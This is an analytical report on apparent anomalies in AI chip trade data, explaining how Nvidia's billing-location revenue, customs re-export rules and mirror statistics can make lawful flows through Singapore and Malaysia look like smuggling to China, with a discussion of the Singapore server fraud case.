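# False positives and legitimate explanations behind apparent AI chip trade anomalies

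## What sales and customs figures record about AI chips

AI chips are processors designed for training and running artificial-intelligence models. Nvidia, an American company, designs the best-known ones, and contract manufacturers, many of them in Taiwan, make the chips and build them into servers. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of the most powerful AI chips to China, but smugglers have evaded the restrictions. Journalists, analysts and officials look for signs of smuggling in chip companies' sales reports and in customs statistics. These figures sometimes show billions of dollars' worth of chips billed to, or arriving in, a place that seems unable to use them.

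The country named in a sales report or customs table is often not the country where the chips are. Many readers have taken anomalies in these figures as proof of diversion, which means sending controlled goods to a buyer or country other than the authorised one. They may sometimes be right, but a pattern flagged as diversion can also have a lawful cause, in which case it is a false positive.

### The controls and the motive

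Early US controls on China's chip industry covered manufacturing equipment and particular companies such as Huawei. In October 2022 the Commerce Department controlled all advanced chips with certain technical characteristics, including Nvidia's A100 and H100. It tightened and widened the rule a year later, according to *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power. Nvidia then designed a weaker chip, the H20, to stay within the rules. China imported almost $18 billion of H20s before April 2025, when the department began to require a licence for those too. The US government lifted the H20 restriction in July 2025, but the Chinese government then restricted H20 imports. In February 2026 US officials began to license small amounts of a stronger chip, the H200, for specific Chinese customers. Nvidia had earned nothing under those licences by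 the time of its *Form 10-Q* (2026), the quarterly report to the US securities regulator for the three months to April.

Chinese buyers want chips that they mostly cannot buy openly, so they pay a premium. Epoch AI estimates that resale prices are perhaps one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. On $100 million of servers, that would leave middlemen $50 million to $100 million. Selling controlled chips is not illegal inside China.

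Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. (An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a unit that lets analysts add up different chip models.) The median would be about a third of all the computing power in China, but only about 3% of the world's stock. The base rate of diversion, meaning how common it is among all flows of a given kind before anyone considers a particular signal, is therefore low for AI chips as a whole. It must be a good deal higher among the kinds of intermediaries named in indictments, though how much higher is hard to say.

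Chinese companies can also rent advanced chips abroad. A firm in Shanghai, for example, can pay a data center in Malaysia for computing time and use it over the internet. The chips stay in Malaysia, where an inspector can still count them. Current US rules generally permit this, subject to end-use restrictions and checks against sanctions lists, and Epoch AI leaves it out of its smuggling estimate. Whether the rules should forbid such rentals is a separate policy question. Chinese demand for computing time at foreign data centers is therefore an ordinary reason for large chip imports into the countries that host them.

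### From the factory to the data center

A contract manufacturer in Taiwan fabricates the silicon for an Nvidia processor, and the same firm or another packages it with memory and tests it. Nvidia records these steps as costs in its accounts, without specifying a country. The finished processor has not yet crossed a border, so customs has no record of it.

Workers then mount the processor on a module, a circuit board with power components and connectors. If the module goes to a server factory abroad, Taiwan's customs office records an export and names the destination country. The receiving country's customs office records an import and names the country of origin, where the goods were made. The two records should roughly agree on this first leg.

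Nvidia's sales report records a chip when Nvidia sells it, whatever route the hardware takes, and lists the sale under the customer's country. For years that was the billing location, the country of the customer's office that receives the invoice. Since the third quarter of Nvidia's fiscal 2026, which ran from late July to late October 2025, it has been the country where the customer has its headquarters, according to The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026). The article describes the old basis as shipping destination, the country to which the seller physically sends the goods, but this looks like a mistake. According to an earlier Nvidia filing quoted by Singapore's Ministry of Trade and Industry in its *Press Statement on Whether DeepSeek Gained Access to US Export-Controlled Chips* (2025), most shipments behind the Singapore revenue,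 then about 22% of the company's total, went to other places. That could not have been the case if Nvidia had listed revenue by shipping destination.

The headquarters method covers only customers that buy directly from Nvidia, such as distributors, server makers and cloud companies. If an American AI company gets its chips through a Taiwanese server maker, the revenue is counted under Taiwan. For the quarter to July 2026, Nvidia (2026) reported $60.1 billion of revenue from customers with headquarters in the United States, $27.0 billion from Taiwan, $7.9 billion from China including Hong Kong and $1.3 billion from everywhere else. The Taiwanese figure had tripled in a year, presumably because big contract manufacturers have their head offices there, and it is almost no evidence about data centers in Taiwan.

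Nvidia's revenue figure for China is even easier to misread. It was $4.6 billion in the quarter to April 2026, although Nvidia says it shipped no data center chips of its Hopper generation (the family of the H100, H200 and H20) to China in that quarter. The figure covers everything Nvidia sells, including processors for PCs and game consoles. It is also based on where customers have their headquarters, and Nvidia warns in the filing that the end customer and the shipping location may be elsewhere.

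The server factory installs the module in a chassis with ordinary processors, storage and network cards. If the finished server leaves the country, customs records a second export, under a different product code and at a higher value because the machine now contains other parts. If the server maker bought the chips on its own account, its reported sales will also include their price, which Nvidia's reported sales already include. Another factory, perhaps in a third country, may fit the servers into racks with switches, power supplies and cooling, which adds one more import and one more export.

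The last customs record is made when the rack enters the country where it will be used. US import statistics record the country of origin. According to the US International Trade Commission's *What is meant by country in merchandise trade statistics?*, shipping goods through a third country does not change their country of origin. The public record ends once the rack has entered the country, because moving a server from one building to another within the same country creates no trade record.

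### How customs statistics sort the goods

Customs offices classify products by Harmonized System (HS) code, the first six digits of which are the same in all countries. The edition due in 2028 will have 5,852 six-digit subheadings, a small number for all traded goods, according to the World Customs Organization's *HS 2028 Amendments* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366% chip shipment surge to Malaysia* points out that a single four-digit heading covers laptops, storage servers and AI servers, so a jump in trade under that heading may have nothing to do with AI.

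A re-export is a good that a country imports and then exports again without substantial change. It counts in both the country's imports and its exports. Transshipment is a looser term for moving goods through a port or airport on the way elsewhere, often without their entering the import and export totals. The distinction matters a lot in places that depend on hub trade, the lawful business of billing, storing, assembling or passing on goods used elsewhere. Re-exports make up roughly 90% of Hong Kong's exports, according to the OECD's *The re-export puzzle* (2026).

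Most countries do not report re-exports separately. The OECD found that only about 30% give their value and destination, and around 20% give the origin. The UN's trade database, Comtrade, always has a country's total exports but may lack the breakdown into domestic goods and re-exports. It counts foreign goods as domestic exports if the exporting country has "substantially transformed" them, so an imported part can be exported as a domestic product if a factory does enough work on it.

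Analysts who distrust one country's figures often turn to mirror statistics, which compare the exporter's and importer's records of the same trade. The difference between the two records is called the mirror gap. It is an unreliable sign of smuggling because the two sides don't record the same thing. The UN's 2010 manual on trade statistics recommends that importers name the country of origin and exporters name the last known destination. Each rule is sensible by itself, but together they produce gaps when goods stop in another country on the way.

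According to the OECD, the value of semiconductors that the United States reported exporting to Mexico in 2024 differed by about $10.2 billion from the value that Mexico reported importing from the United States. American firms had imported chips made in other countries and re-exported them to Mexico. The United States recorded these chips as exports to Mexico, but Mexico recorded them as imports from the countries where they were made.

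Some of this may improve. Importers can also record the country the goods were dispatched from, known as the country of consignment. In the US–Mexico case, that would have been the United States. The UN Statistics Division's *Towards the new IMTS* (2025), a presentation on the draft successor to the 2010 manual, lists consignment as a recommended second entry for imports and encourages countries to record the origin of re-exports. The UN Statistical Commission (2026) adopted the new manual in March 2026. National offices still have to implement it, and the figures for 2025 and earlier predate it.

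Smaller discrepancies come from prices and dates. Importers usually include freight and insurance in the value of goods and exporters leave them out, so the import figure tends to be higher for the same shipment. The US Census Bureau, however, excludes freight and insurance from import values. Its monthly figures also contain a few transactions from earlier months whose paperwork came late. Buyers cause bigger swings by front-loading, or buying early to beat a tariff, licence rule or other deadline, which can put a year's purchases into one or two months. Anyone looking for Taiwan's trade in AI servers in the UN database may not find it under Taiwan's name. UN Comtrade's *Taiwan, Province of China Trade Data* explains that the data are listed under "Other Asia, not elsewhere specified".

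### A $100 million order in five records

Suppose an American cloud company's purchasing office in Singapore orders $100 million of servers from Nvidia and receives the invoice. A contract manufacturer builds the servers in Taiwan and ships them to Malaysia, where another factory fits them into racks and tests them. The racks then fly to a data center in Texas. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that freight is free and that the work in Malaysia changes neither the value of the goods nor their legal origin.

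| Record | Country named | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's sales, by billing location | Singapore | $100 million |
| Singapore's customs statistics | none, as the goods never went there | $0 |
| Taiwan's exports | Malaysia (destination) | $100 million |
| Malaysia's imports | Taiwan (origin and consignment) | $100 million |
| Malaysia's exports | United States (destination) | $100 million |
| US imports | Taiwan (origin) | $100 million |
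| Sum of the column | | $500 million |

Adding up the whole column would count one order as $500 million of trade, though few people would do that. A more likely mistake is to add Nvidia's Singapore revenue to Malaysia's imports and conclude that $200 million of AI hardware has gone into Southeast Asia, when none of it stayed there. Under Nvidia's present method, the first line would list the United States instead of Singapore, which would remove half of that apparent $200 million even though the hardware took the same route.

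The mirror statistics look worse, because Malaysia reports $100 million of exports to the United States while the United States reports no imports from Malaysia. The United States instead reports $100 million of imports from Taiwan that Taiwan did not record as exports to the United States. The OECD looks for equal and opposite gaps like these, which it calls "symmetric asymmetries", as a sign that goods have passed through an intermediary country, and it corrects its own trade dataset accordingly. Both gaps would close if US customs decided that filling the racks in Malaysia was enough work to change the goods' legal origin.

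If a broker in Malaysia instead relabels the racks and sends them to Shenzhen rather than Texas, Nvidia still reports $100 million for Singapore, Taiwan still reports an export to Malaysia, and Malaysia still reports an import from Taiwan. The figures that tend to start rumours are therefore the same whether the trade is honest or criminal. The records differ further down the table, where Malaysia's export to the United States is now absent or false and the American import from Taiwan is missing. Even that is hard to see from outside, because US statistics show nothing from Malaysia in either case, and a missing $100 million is easy to overlook among all the computers that the United States buys from Taiwan.

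A pattern can be called a false positive only once someone has established a lawful cause, for instance with delivery records from Texas or a count of the serial numbers in the racks. Finding a route that fits the figures does not prove either a lawful cause or diversion, so without such evidence the pattern remains unexplained. A lawful cause for one flow does not show that other flows are lawful, because the same Malaysian factory could ship one order to Texas and the next to Shenzhen.

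## Nvidia's Singapore revenue, 2023 to 2026

Between 2023 and 2025 Nvidia reported a large and growing share of its revenue under Singapore, a city-state of about six million people. Nvidia was recording where its customers received their invoices, and it says that very few of the goods went to Singapore. Many readers assumed that the chips went there, concluding at first that Singapore was filling its data centers with them and later that middlemen were sending them on to China. Nvidia's explanation accounts well for the revenue figure but less well for where the chips ended up.

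### The figures

Nvidia reported $2.7 billion in revenue from Singapore for the quarter to October 2023, or 15% of its $18.1 billion total. For the same quarter a year later, it reported $7.7 billion, or 22% of $35.1 billion. For all of fiscal 2025, which ended in January 2025, the figure was $23.7 billion, or 18%. Shipments to Singapore made up less than 2% of Nvidia's total revenue that year, according to Voronoi (2025), a site that publishes charts. Nvidia said on its *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025) that Singapore accounted for 22% of billed revenue in the quarter to July 2025.

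The filings also contain nine-month totals, so subtraction gives the share for some of the periods in between.

| Selected period | Billed to Singapore | Share of Nvidia's revenue |
|---|---|---|
| February–July 2022 | $1.4 billion | 9.5% |
| August–October 2022 | $0.5 billion | 9.0% |
| February–July 2023 | $1.8 billion | 8.7% |
| August–October 2023 | $2.7 billion | 14.9% |
| February–July 2024 | $9.7 billion | 17.2% |
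| August–October 2024 | $7.7 billion | 21.9% |
| November 2024–January 2025 | $6.3 billion | 16% |
| May–July 2025 | $10.3 billion | 22% |

Singapore's share of Nvidia's revenue more than doubled after the United States began controlling exports of advanced AI chips in October 2022, but not immediately. It was about 9% before the controls and slightly lower in mid-2023, when they had been in force for months. It jumped in the quarter to October 2023, when Nvidia's data center revenue was almost four times what it had been a year earlier. The timing does not rule out diversion, because smugglers may have needed time to get organised, but it fits a boom in orders from big cloud companies at least as well.

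A single large customer could also have caused the rise in Singapore's share from 15% to 22% by having its invoices sent to a Singapore office. The rise was worth about $2.5 billion in the quarter to October 2024, when three direct customers each accounted for 12% of Nvidia's revenue, or about $4.2 billion. Nvidia has not said whether anything like this happened.

### Invoices and deliveries

A multinational company may buy goods for the whole group through one subsidiary. That subsidiary signs the contract, pays the invoice and tells the supplier where to send the goods, then charges the sister company that uses them. Tan See Leng, then Singapore's second minister for trade and industry, told parliament in February 2025 that global companies commonly centralize billing in their hubs (Gao and Heijmans, 2025, *Singapore buys only small amount of Nvidia chips, official says*).

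Nvidia notes in its October 2024 filing that some direct customers use outside companies to finish building their systems. The chips may go to those companies before they reach a data center, so even a table of Nvidia's deliveries by country would not necessarily show where the chips would be used.

Nvidia was slow to explain that goods billed to Singapore might be shipped elsewhere. In its October 2023 filing, it said only that it assigned revenue by "the billing location of the customer". By October 2024, it had added a warning that the goods might go elsewhere, using Singapore as the example and calling shipments there "insignificant".

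Nvidia later said in a quarterly filing, quoted by the hardware news site Wccftech, that customers use Singapore to centralize invoicing and that its products are "almost always shipped elsewhere". It added that over 99% of the controlled data center compute revenue billed to Singapore was for orders from US-based customers.

Wccftech defended Nvidia but misdescribed why the revenue was attributed to Singapore. It called Singapore a "transshipment hub" and said Nvidia records the sale there because its Singapore entity issues the invoice. Transshipped chips would pass through Singapore, but Nvidia said its chips almost always go elsewhere. The revenue table was also based on where the customer received the invoice, regardless of which part of Nvidia sent it. Wccftech suggested tax, logistics and regulatory strategy as reasons for the arrangement, though it acknowledged that Nvidia had not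 disclosed any.

### How the claim spread

In November 2023, early news coverage treated Nvidia's Singapore revenue as good news for the country. A CNBC article, also published by NBC Washington as *One tiny country drove 15% of Nvidia's revenue*, set out to explain why Singapore "needs so many chips". An analyst at Maybank thought data centers were the reason, and analysts at Citi pointed to specialized cloud companies building data centers in the region. Mothership (2023), a Singapore news site, called the country the fourth largest purchaser of Nvidia's chips. Tech Wire Asia called it the "powerhouse" behind Nvidia's revenue and reported that Singapore revenue had grown by 404% in a year, about twice as fast as the company's total.

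Some coverage also calculated spending per resident. The quarter's $2.7 billion comes to about $450 per person in Singapore, compared with less than $20 in the United States. The calculation makes little sense for companies that buy on behalf of operations in other countries.

The data center explanation assumed no wrongdoing, but it was probably wrong for most of the revenue. Nvidia's statement that shipments to Singapore were insignificant dates from a year later, so it does not cover 2023, but it would be odd if billions of dollars' worth of chips had gone to Singapore in 2023 and hardly any in 2024. The explanation also led readers to think the chips were physically in Singapore. Those who then noticed how little room Singapore has for data centers could easily conclude that the chips had since left.

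That conclusion became popular in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek launched a free AI assistant that had apparently cost far less to build than its American rivals. US technology stocks lost about $1 trillion in value, and people wondered which chips DeepSeek had used. Nvidia had listed 22% of its revenue under Singapore in what was then its most recent quarterly filing.

US lawmakers singled out Singapore that month in a letter to Mike Waltz, then the national security adviser, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026). They urged strict licensing requirements for countries unwilling to crack down on shipments to China. Gao and Heijmans report that Trump administration officials were also looking into whether DeepSeek had bought Nvidia chips through third parties in Singapore. The revenue figure made the supposed trade look enormous, but the investigation was justified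 without it, because a middleman can operate in Singapore regardless of how much revenue Nvidia records there.

Singapore's Ministry of Trade and Industry replied on 1 February. It quoted Nvidia's sentence about shipments and passed on the company's explanation of who the customers were: major US and European companies with operations in Singapore, many of which used those operations to buy chips for products destined for the United States and other Western countries. Nvidia also said there was no reason to believe DeepSeek had obtained export-controlled products from Singapore.

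On 18 February, Tan told parliament that products Nvidia sold and physically delivered to Singapore made up less than 1% of its overall revenue in the quarter to October 2024, and that large enterprises and the government were using most of them.

Nvidia listed $7.7 billion under Singapore that quarter, and 1% of its overall revenue was $351 million. If Tan's number is right, at least $7.3 billion of the Singapore revenue, or 95%, was for goods that Nvidia delivered elsewhere, so the 22% cannot be evidence that chips were piling up in Singapore, for local use or for smuggling.

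The number does not show that the remaining chips all went to legitimate buyers. Up to $351 million of hardware in three months seems negligible only because Nvidia is so big. The fiscal 2025 figure of less than 2% could mean up to $2.6 billion of deliveries over the year. Tan himself qualified his statement that billing was separate from shipping, saying this was the case "so far from our checks".

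Suspicion persisted after the correction. Voronoi, for example, reported both the invoicing explanation and the small share of shipments, then described Singapore and other intermediary locations as conduits.

### What the headquarters figures add

Critics of billing-based reporting say it hides where the chips go. Nvidia partly conceded the point when it began listing revenue by the location of its customers' headquarters. In its filing for the quarter to October 2025, Nvidia explained that the billing location had often been a centralized invoicing office, and that headquarters better showed where its revenue came from.

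Nvidia's *Segment Information* (2026), a note in the fiscal 2026 annual report, applies the headquarters method to the past three fiscal years and no longer lists Singapore separately. Nvidia (2026) uses the same method for the quarter to April 2026. Any customers with headquarters in Singapore are now in "Other", which made up 1.6% of revenue in that quarter. Comparing this 1.6% with the 22% of July 2025 would wrongly suggest that the Singapore business had collapsed, because the two figures measure different things.

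Nvidia also recalculated older periods, so it is possible to see the same quarter both ways. These are its figures for the quarter to October 2024:

| Country | By billing location | By customer headquarters |
|---|---|---|
| United States | $14.8 billion | $19.6 billion |
| Singapore | $7.7 billion | not listed |
| China, including Hong Kong | $5.4 billion | $8.1 billion |
| Taiwan | $5.2 billion | $6.2 billion |
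| All other countries | $2.0 billion | $1.1 billion |
| Total | $35.1 billion | $35.1 billion |

The right-hand column is good evidence for the invoicing explanation. All customers headquartered outside the United States, China and Taiwan, including any in Singapore, accounted for only $1.1 billion. At least $6.6 billion of the $7.7 billion billed to Singapore must therefore have come from companies headquartered in the United States, China or Taiwan. Most of the Singapore revenue clearly came from the local offices of foreign companies.

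The same column's figures for China are less favorable to Nvidia and the ministry. Companies with headquarters in China bought $8.1 billion, but Nvidia had listed only $5.4 billion under China, so at least $2.7 billion of their invoices must have gone to offices elsewhere. Even if Chinese companies accounted for all $2.0 billion in the "other countries" line, another $0.7 billion of their invoices went to offices in Singapore, the United States or Taiwan. Singapore seems the most likely, although the filings do not show which location it was.

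There is a simple lawful explanation, since Nvidia could still sell the H20 to China without a licence in 2024 and the totals also include gaming chips and other products. But if some of those invoices did go to Singapore, the ministry left out part of the business when it described Western companies buying for Western countries. The old method certainly understated Nvidia's sales to Chinese companies. For all of fiscal 2025, it put China at $17.1 billion, while the headquarters method gives $25.0 billion.

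Critics still cannot tell from Nvidia's revenue tables which countries its products are delivered to. Nvidia evidently has delivery records, since it has called shipments to Singapore insignificant. It has disclosed a little more about Taiwan, estimating that 76% of its fiscal 2026 data center revenue from customers headquartered there was for end customers based in the United States and Europe. It does not say where the end customers for the other 24% are based.

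### Servers that other companies sell

Because Nvidia's revenue tables cover only direct customers, a smuggler who buys finished servers from another company never appears in them.

Resale by server makers also limits what the 99% figure can prove. The large server makers Dell and Super Micro are American. If either received Nvidia's invoices in Singapore, its purchases would count as orders from a US-based customer, including any chips in servers it later sold to a dishonest buyer. Nvidia has not named the customers behind the 99%, so outsiders cannot check how many of them use the chips themselves. The figure, which covers only controlled data center products, leaves at most about $100 million for all other customers in the quarter to July 2025. This caps Nvidia's direct sales to them, but not resale.

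### The fraud case

Singapore has a criminal case of this kind. Police and customs officers began investigating in February 2025 after an anonymous tip. On 27 February, nine days after Tan's statement to parliament, prosecutors charged three men with fraud over purchases of servers. In March, prosecutors told a court that the case involved transactions worth $390 million (Reuters, *Singapore prosecutors say US server fraud case involves $390 million of transactions*, 2025).

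Preliminary investigations showed that Dell and Super Micro servers, possibly containing Nvidia chips, went to companies in Singapore, which then exported them to Malaysia (Chua, 2026, *Nvidia chips case*). A similar argument soon arose over Malaysia's own chip and server imports.

Prosecutors have charged the accused with lying to the companies that sold the servers. Three of the accused ran the Aperia group of companies: chief executive Alan Wei Zhaolun, head of sales Aaron Woon Guo Jie, and chief financial officer Jenny Lim, whom prosecutors charged in April 2026. Between November 2023 and February 2025, they allegedly told Dell, Super Micro and Asus that an Aperia company would be the end user of the servers, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges* (2026). Li Ming, who controlled the company Luxuriate Your Life,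 allegedly told Super Micro that the company would keep the servers and lease them to other businesses.

Police also accuse Wei of putting about S$38 million of criminal proceeds into a S$55 million house. If that is true, the resale business was very profitable.

In November 2026, prosecutors brought 41 charges against a fifth person, Shi Bingzhe, relating to 917 servers that two other companies had acquired from Aperia International. AsiaOne reports that the case has brought five people and six companies to court so far. The $390 million figure dates from March 2025 and may not match the current scope of the case.

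*Nvidia chips case* reported in July that Wei and the Aperia companies are contesting all the charges (Alkhatib, 2026). Their lawyers asked the authorities to consider the "regulatory flux" at the time and said the transactions had to comply with the rules of several jurisdictions.

The investigation came from a tip, not from the revenue table, so the case doesn't prove that the suspicion about Nvidia's revenue was right, though some people think it does. Singapore media linked the case to possible transfers of chips to DeepSeek, according to The Edge Malaysia's *Singapore prosecutors say US server fraud case involves US$390m of transactions* (2025). But Nvidia did not sell the servers to the accused. It would have recorded the chips when it sold them to the server makers, under the country where those companies were invoiced. If Super Micro's invoices went to California, for instance, the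 chips would have added to US revenue even though the servers later passed through Singapore.

Nvidia listed $23.7 billion under Singapore in fiscal 2025 alone, about sixty times the $390 million in the case, and that $390 million includes the price of everything else in the servers. Prosecutors have surely not found every smuggler, so the case does not put an upper limit on diversion through Singapore, but it also gives no reason to think that the other $23 billion was diverted.

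Tan's 1% figure also does not clear the accused, because it and the prosecutors' account can both be correct. Tan was counting products that Nvidia sold and delivered to Singapore, which excludes servers from Dell's Singapore branch. The servers may not have counted as deliveries to Singapore either. According to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026), they went through to Malaysia "without entering the Singapore market".

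Convictions would show that the accused deceived the sellers about who would use the servers. If the chips were subject to US export controls, as Chua reports the authorities think most likely, that would amount to diversion to an unauthorised buyer. Convictions would not show that the servers reached China. Singapore does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, so prosecutors have relied on its ordinary fraud laws, which do not require them to prove the final destination.

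According to AsiaOne, the police have tried to find out whether the servers left Malaysia, and their investigation also covers Megaspeed, a cloud company on the US trade blacklist since November 2026. They need records from the servers' origin and destination countries. The Ministry of Home Affairs says that Super Micro has provided limited cooperation, and that repeated requests to the US Department of Justice and the FBI since September 2025 have produced little information about the company.

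## Malaysia's chip and server import surge of 2025

Taiwan exported about $6.45 billion of computer equipment to Malaysia in the first four months of 2025, more than in all of 2024. Several news sites described the goods as Nvidia chips and suspected that middlemen were sending them on to China. Centralized invoicing explains most of Nvidia's Singapore revenue but not these exports, because the statistics record where exporters physically send their goods. Malaysia's data center boom, the usual innocent explanation, was real, but the country's data centers probably did not have room for everything that arrived that year.

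### The figures

The best-known numbers come from @kakashiii111, an anonymous X user who attributed them to the Taiwanese government. Nenni copied the whole post to a semiconductor forum in *Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Malaysia Break New Record*.

| Period | Value | Increase, according to the post |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $817 million | |
| 2023 | $1.276 billion | |
| 2024 | $4.877 billion | nearly 300% on 2023 |
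| January 2025 | $1.12 billion | nearly 700% on a year earlier |
| February 2025 | $627 million | |
| March 2025 | $1.96 billion | 3,400% on 2023 |
| April 2025 | $2.74 billion | 3,400% on 2023 |

The user wrote that Malaysia had imported these amounts of GPUs (graphics processing units, the kind of processor Nvidia sells for AI). This was imprecise because Taiwan's data show exports to Malaysia, and the user did not say which product code the data covered.

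In April, Tom's Hardware had reported an even bigger percentage increase. It put Taiwan's March exports of computer systems to Malaysia at $1.874 billion, 366% more than the $402 million of March 2024 and 55,117% more than the $3.4 million of March 2023. With a base that small, the percentage depends almost entirely on what happened to ship in one month of 2023. If Taiwan had sent Malaysia another $6.6 million of servers that March, equivalent to around 25 AI servers at 2025 prices, the increase would have been about 18,600%. The increase in dollars, about $1.87 billion, would have been practically the same.

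Published values for March 2025 also disagree, although all of them relied on Taiwanese government data. Tom's Hardware gave $1.87 billion, @kakashiii111 gave $1.96 billion, and TrendForce's *Malaysia's April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025) gave $2.40 billion. Taiwan's exports of all goods to Malaysia that month totaled $3.60 billion, according to the Taiwan ASEAN Studies Center's *Taiwan-ASEAN Trade Statistics March 2025* (2025). Any of the three values would fit within that total, so it does not show which is correct.

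The comparisons with earlier years are more useful. A rise of 3,400% to $1.96 billion implies a base of about $56 million in March 2023, not the $3.4 million Tom's Hardware reported, so the X user must have counted a broader group of goods. Their figures differ by about $53 million in March 2023 and $86 million in March 2025, which is what a slightly broader group would produce. Tom's Hardware said its figure covered all computers, including laptops, but it may have covered only one subdivision that excludes laptops.

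TrendForce's figure of $2.40 billion for March 2025 does not fit this pattern. A broader group of goods would give higher values in both years, but TrendForce has the highest value for March 2025 and a March 2024 value of only $161 million, less than half the Tom's Hardware figure. TrendForce published its article on 12 May, after the April data had come out, so it may have labelled an April value as March. The best estimates for March 2025 are $1.87 billion for the narrower group and $1.96 billion for the broader one. Even if $2.40 billion were correct, the four-month total would be only 7% higher.

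### How the claim spread

Malaysia was already under suspicion. Fortune (2025) reported in March that the United States had asked the country to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips. The trade minister, Zafrul Aziz, said Washington wanted to make sure that servers did not "suddenly move to another ship".

On 15 April, Lennart Heim, a researcher who studies AI chips and export controls, posted on X about Taiwan's exports of "likely AI chips" to Malaysia, crediting @kakashiii111. He suggested that buyers might be rushing to beat a US export rule due on 15 May, or that Malaysia might be processing the goods before shipping them elsewhere. Tom's Hardware embedded his post in its April article and repeated the first explanation in its own text, but not the second. The article also warned that the product code does not distinguish AI servers from cheap laptops.

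The 8 May post by @kakashiii111 included none of these caveats. The Taiwanese site TechNews picked up the post, and TrendForce summarized the TechNews article in English. TrendForce repeated Tom's Hardware's warning about product codes and noted that the final destination was unclear. It still called the goods GPU imports in its headline and said most came from Nvidia.

Tom's Hardware's *GPU imports to Malaysia surge by 3,400% in 2025*, published in May, relied on the X post and TechNews. The article called the whole amount GPUs and left out the warning the site had given a month earlier. The headline also said the rise happened "in 2025", when it was measured from 2023. One commenter complained that the site should have found the official source instead of relying on a random Twitter user.

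Malaysian media were covering the story by 13 May. Law (2025), in *Malaysia Sees A 3,400% Increase In GPU Imports This Year*, cited Tom's Hardware and wrote that import volume had risen by 3,400%, although the data measured value. He called evasion of US controls one of the "widely accepted" reasons. Ali (2025), in *Malaysia GPU imports jump 3,400 percent amid stockpiling and trans-shipment scrutiny*, was more careful and noted that no public data showed where the GPUs ended up.

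| Account | Some goods may not be AI hardware | Buyers may be beating a deadline | Malaysia may be processing goods for others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heim, 15 April | Yes, "likely" AI chips | Yes | Yes |
| Tom's Hardware, April | Yes | Yes | Only in Heim's embedded post |
| @kakashiii111, 8 May | No | No | No |
| TrendForce, 12 May | Yes | No | No |
| Tom's Hardware, May | No | Mentions stockpiling | No |
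| Law, 13 May | No | No | No |

The post also claimed that Malaysia accounted for about 13% of Nvidia's revenue, and this claim spread just as widely. The user got the figure by dividing the $5.33 billion of exports from February to April by Nvidia's expected revenue of $43 billion for the quarter. The division gives 12.4%, but the bigger problem is that it counts the full price of every server as Nvidia revenue, when that price also includes other companies' parts and the server maker's margin. The user also accused Nvidia of inventing a reporting method that hid Malaysia by listing revenue by billing location. The May article on Tom's Hardware called the method new as well, but Nvidia was already using it in its October 2023 filing.

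### The data center boom in Johor

Malaysia was one of the busiest data center markets in the world, though much of the coverage treated it as an unlikely place for so many servers. Property consultancy Knight Frank counted more than $10 billion of data center investment there in 2023 and three times as much in 2024 (Chandler, 2025, *Malaysia aspires to provide the backbone of the global AI boom*).

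Most of the construction was in Johor, the state across the strait from Singapore. Singapore stopped approving large new data centers in 2019 because they used so much water and electricity. It lifted the ban in 2022, but developers had already turned to Johor, where land was cheap and power was plentiful. Companies with projects there include Microsoft, Oracle, Google's parent Alphabet and the Chinese operator GDS.

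AI made Malaysia a more attractive location for data centers because a model can be trained thousands of miles from the people who want it. A data center that serves online games or stock traders needs to be close to its users, because delays of milliseconds matter, but training consists of long computations on a fixed set of data. Malaysia could therefore compete for customers from anywhere, including China.

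AMRO, which monitors the economies of East and Southeast Asia, puts Malaysia's data center capacity at 505 megawatts in 2024, including 397 in Johor, in its *Annual Consultation Report Malaysia 2026* (2026). Johor had almost none in 2020. National capacity reached between 860 megawatts and one gigawatt by the end of 2025, and AMRO expects three to four gigawatts by 2029.

Chandler cites an estimate from DC Byte, a market research firm, that puts data center capacity in Johor alone at more than 1,500 megawatts in 2024. That is nearly four times AMRO's figure for existing capacity in the state. AMRO also lists 899 megawatts of future supply there, which brings its total to about 1,300 megawatts, so DC Byte was presumably counting unfinished projects too. Treating its estimate as the capacity available for servers in 2024 would make the data center explanation look much stronger than it is.

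The data center boom can account for the timing of the surge. Investment in Malaysian data centers passed $10 billion in 2023, and exports from Taiwan took off that December. Tom's Hardware treated the timing as a reason for suspicion because the United States had tightened its chip controls shortly before, but either explanation would lead us to expect an increase at about that time.

### Would the servers have fitted?

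A rough calculation can test whether Malaysian data centers had enough power capacity for the imports. Dividing the value of the imports by a price per GPU gives the number of GPUs, and multiplying that by the power each one needs gives the capacity required.

The price per GPU can be estimated from figures Epoch AI quotes for one large importer, the cloud company Megaspeed, which brought in at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware containing at least 136,000 GPUs. That is about $34,000 per GPU, including each GPU's share of the cost of the rest of the server. The servers in the Singapore fraud allegations against Aperia were cheaper, at about $25,000 per GPU. A Chinese company agreed to pay a broker a higher price, $120 million for 2,400 GPUs, or $50,000 each.

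Nvidia lists a maximum draw of 10.2 kilowatts for its server with eight H100s and about 14.3 kilowatts for the equivalent with eight of the newer B200s, or 1.3 and 1.8 kilowatts per GPU. Cooling and networking also need power. Assuming these add 30%, the total for a B200 is 2.3 kilowatts.

The four-month total of $6.45 billion would buy about 190,000 GPUs at $34,000 each. At 1.8 kilowatts per GPU, they would need about 340 megawatts.

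The full-year total has to be estimated. Subtracting the X user's figures from Taiwan's total exports to Malaysia leaves about $1.6 billion of other goods in March and $1.5 billion in April. If other goods stayed near that level, computer exports were about $1.0 billion in May, $0.9 billion in June, $1.5 billion in September and $1.9 billion in October. Applying the average for those four months to each month from May to December gives about $17 billion for 2025.

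| Assumptions | January–April, $6.45 billion | Full year, about $17 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $50,000 and 1.3 kW per GPU | 129,000 GPUs, 170 MW | 340,000 GPUs, 440 MW |
| $34,000 and 1.8 kW per GPU | 190,000 GPUs, 340 MW | 500,000 GPUs, 900 MW |
| $25,000 and 2.3 kW per GPU | 258,000 GPUs, 590 MW | 680,000 GPUs, 1,560 MW |

The last row is too strict because it combines an older chip's price with a newer chip's power needs. The first row does the reverse, so it is too lenient.

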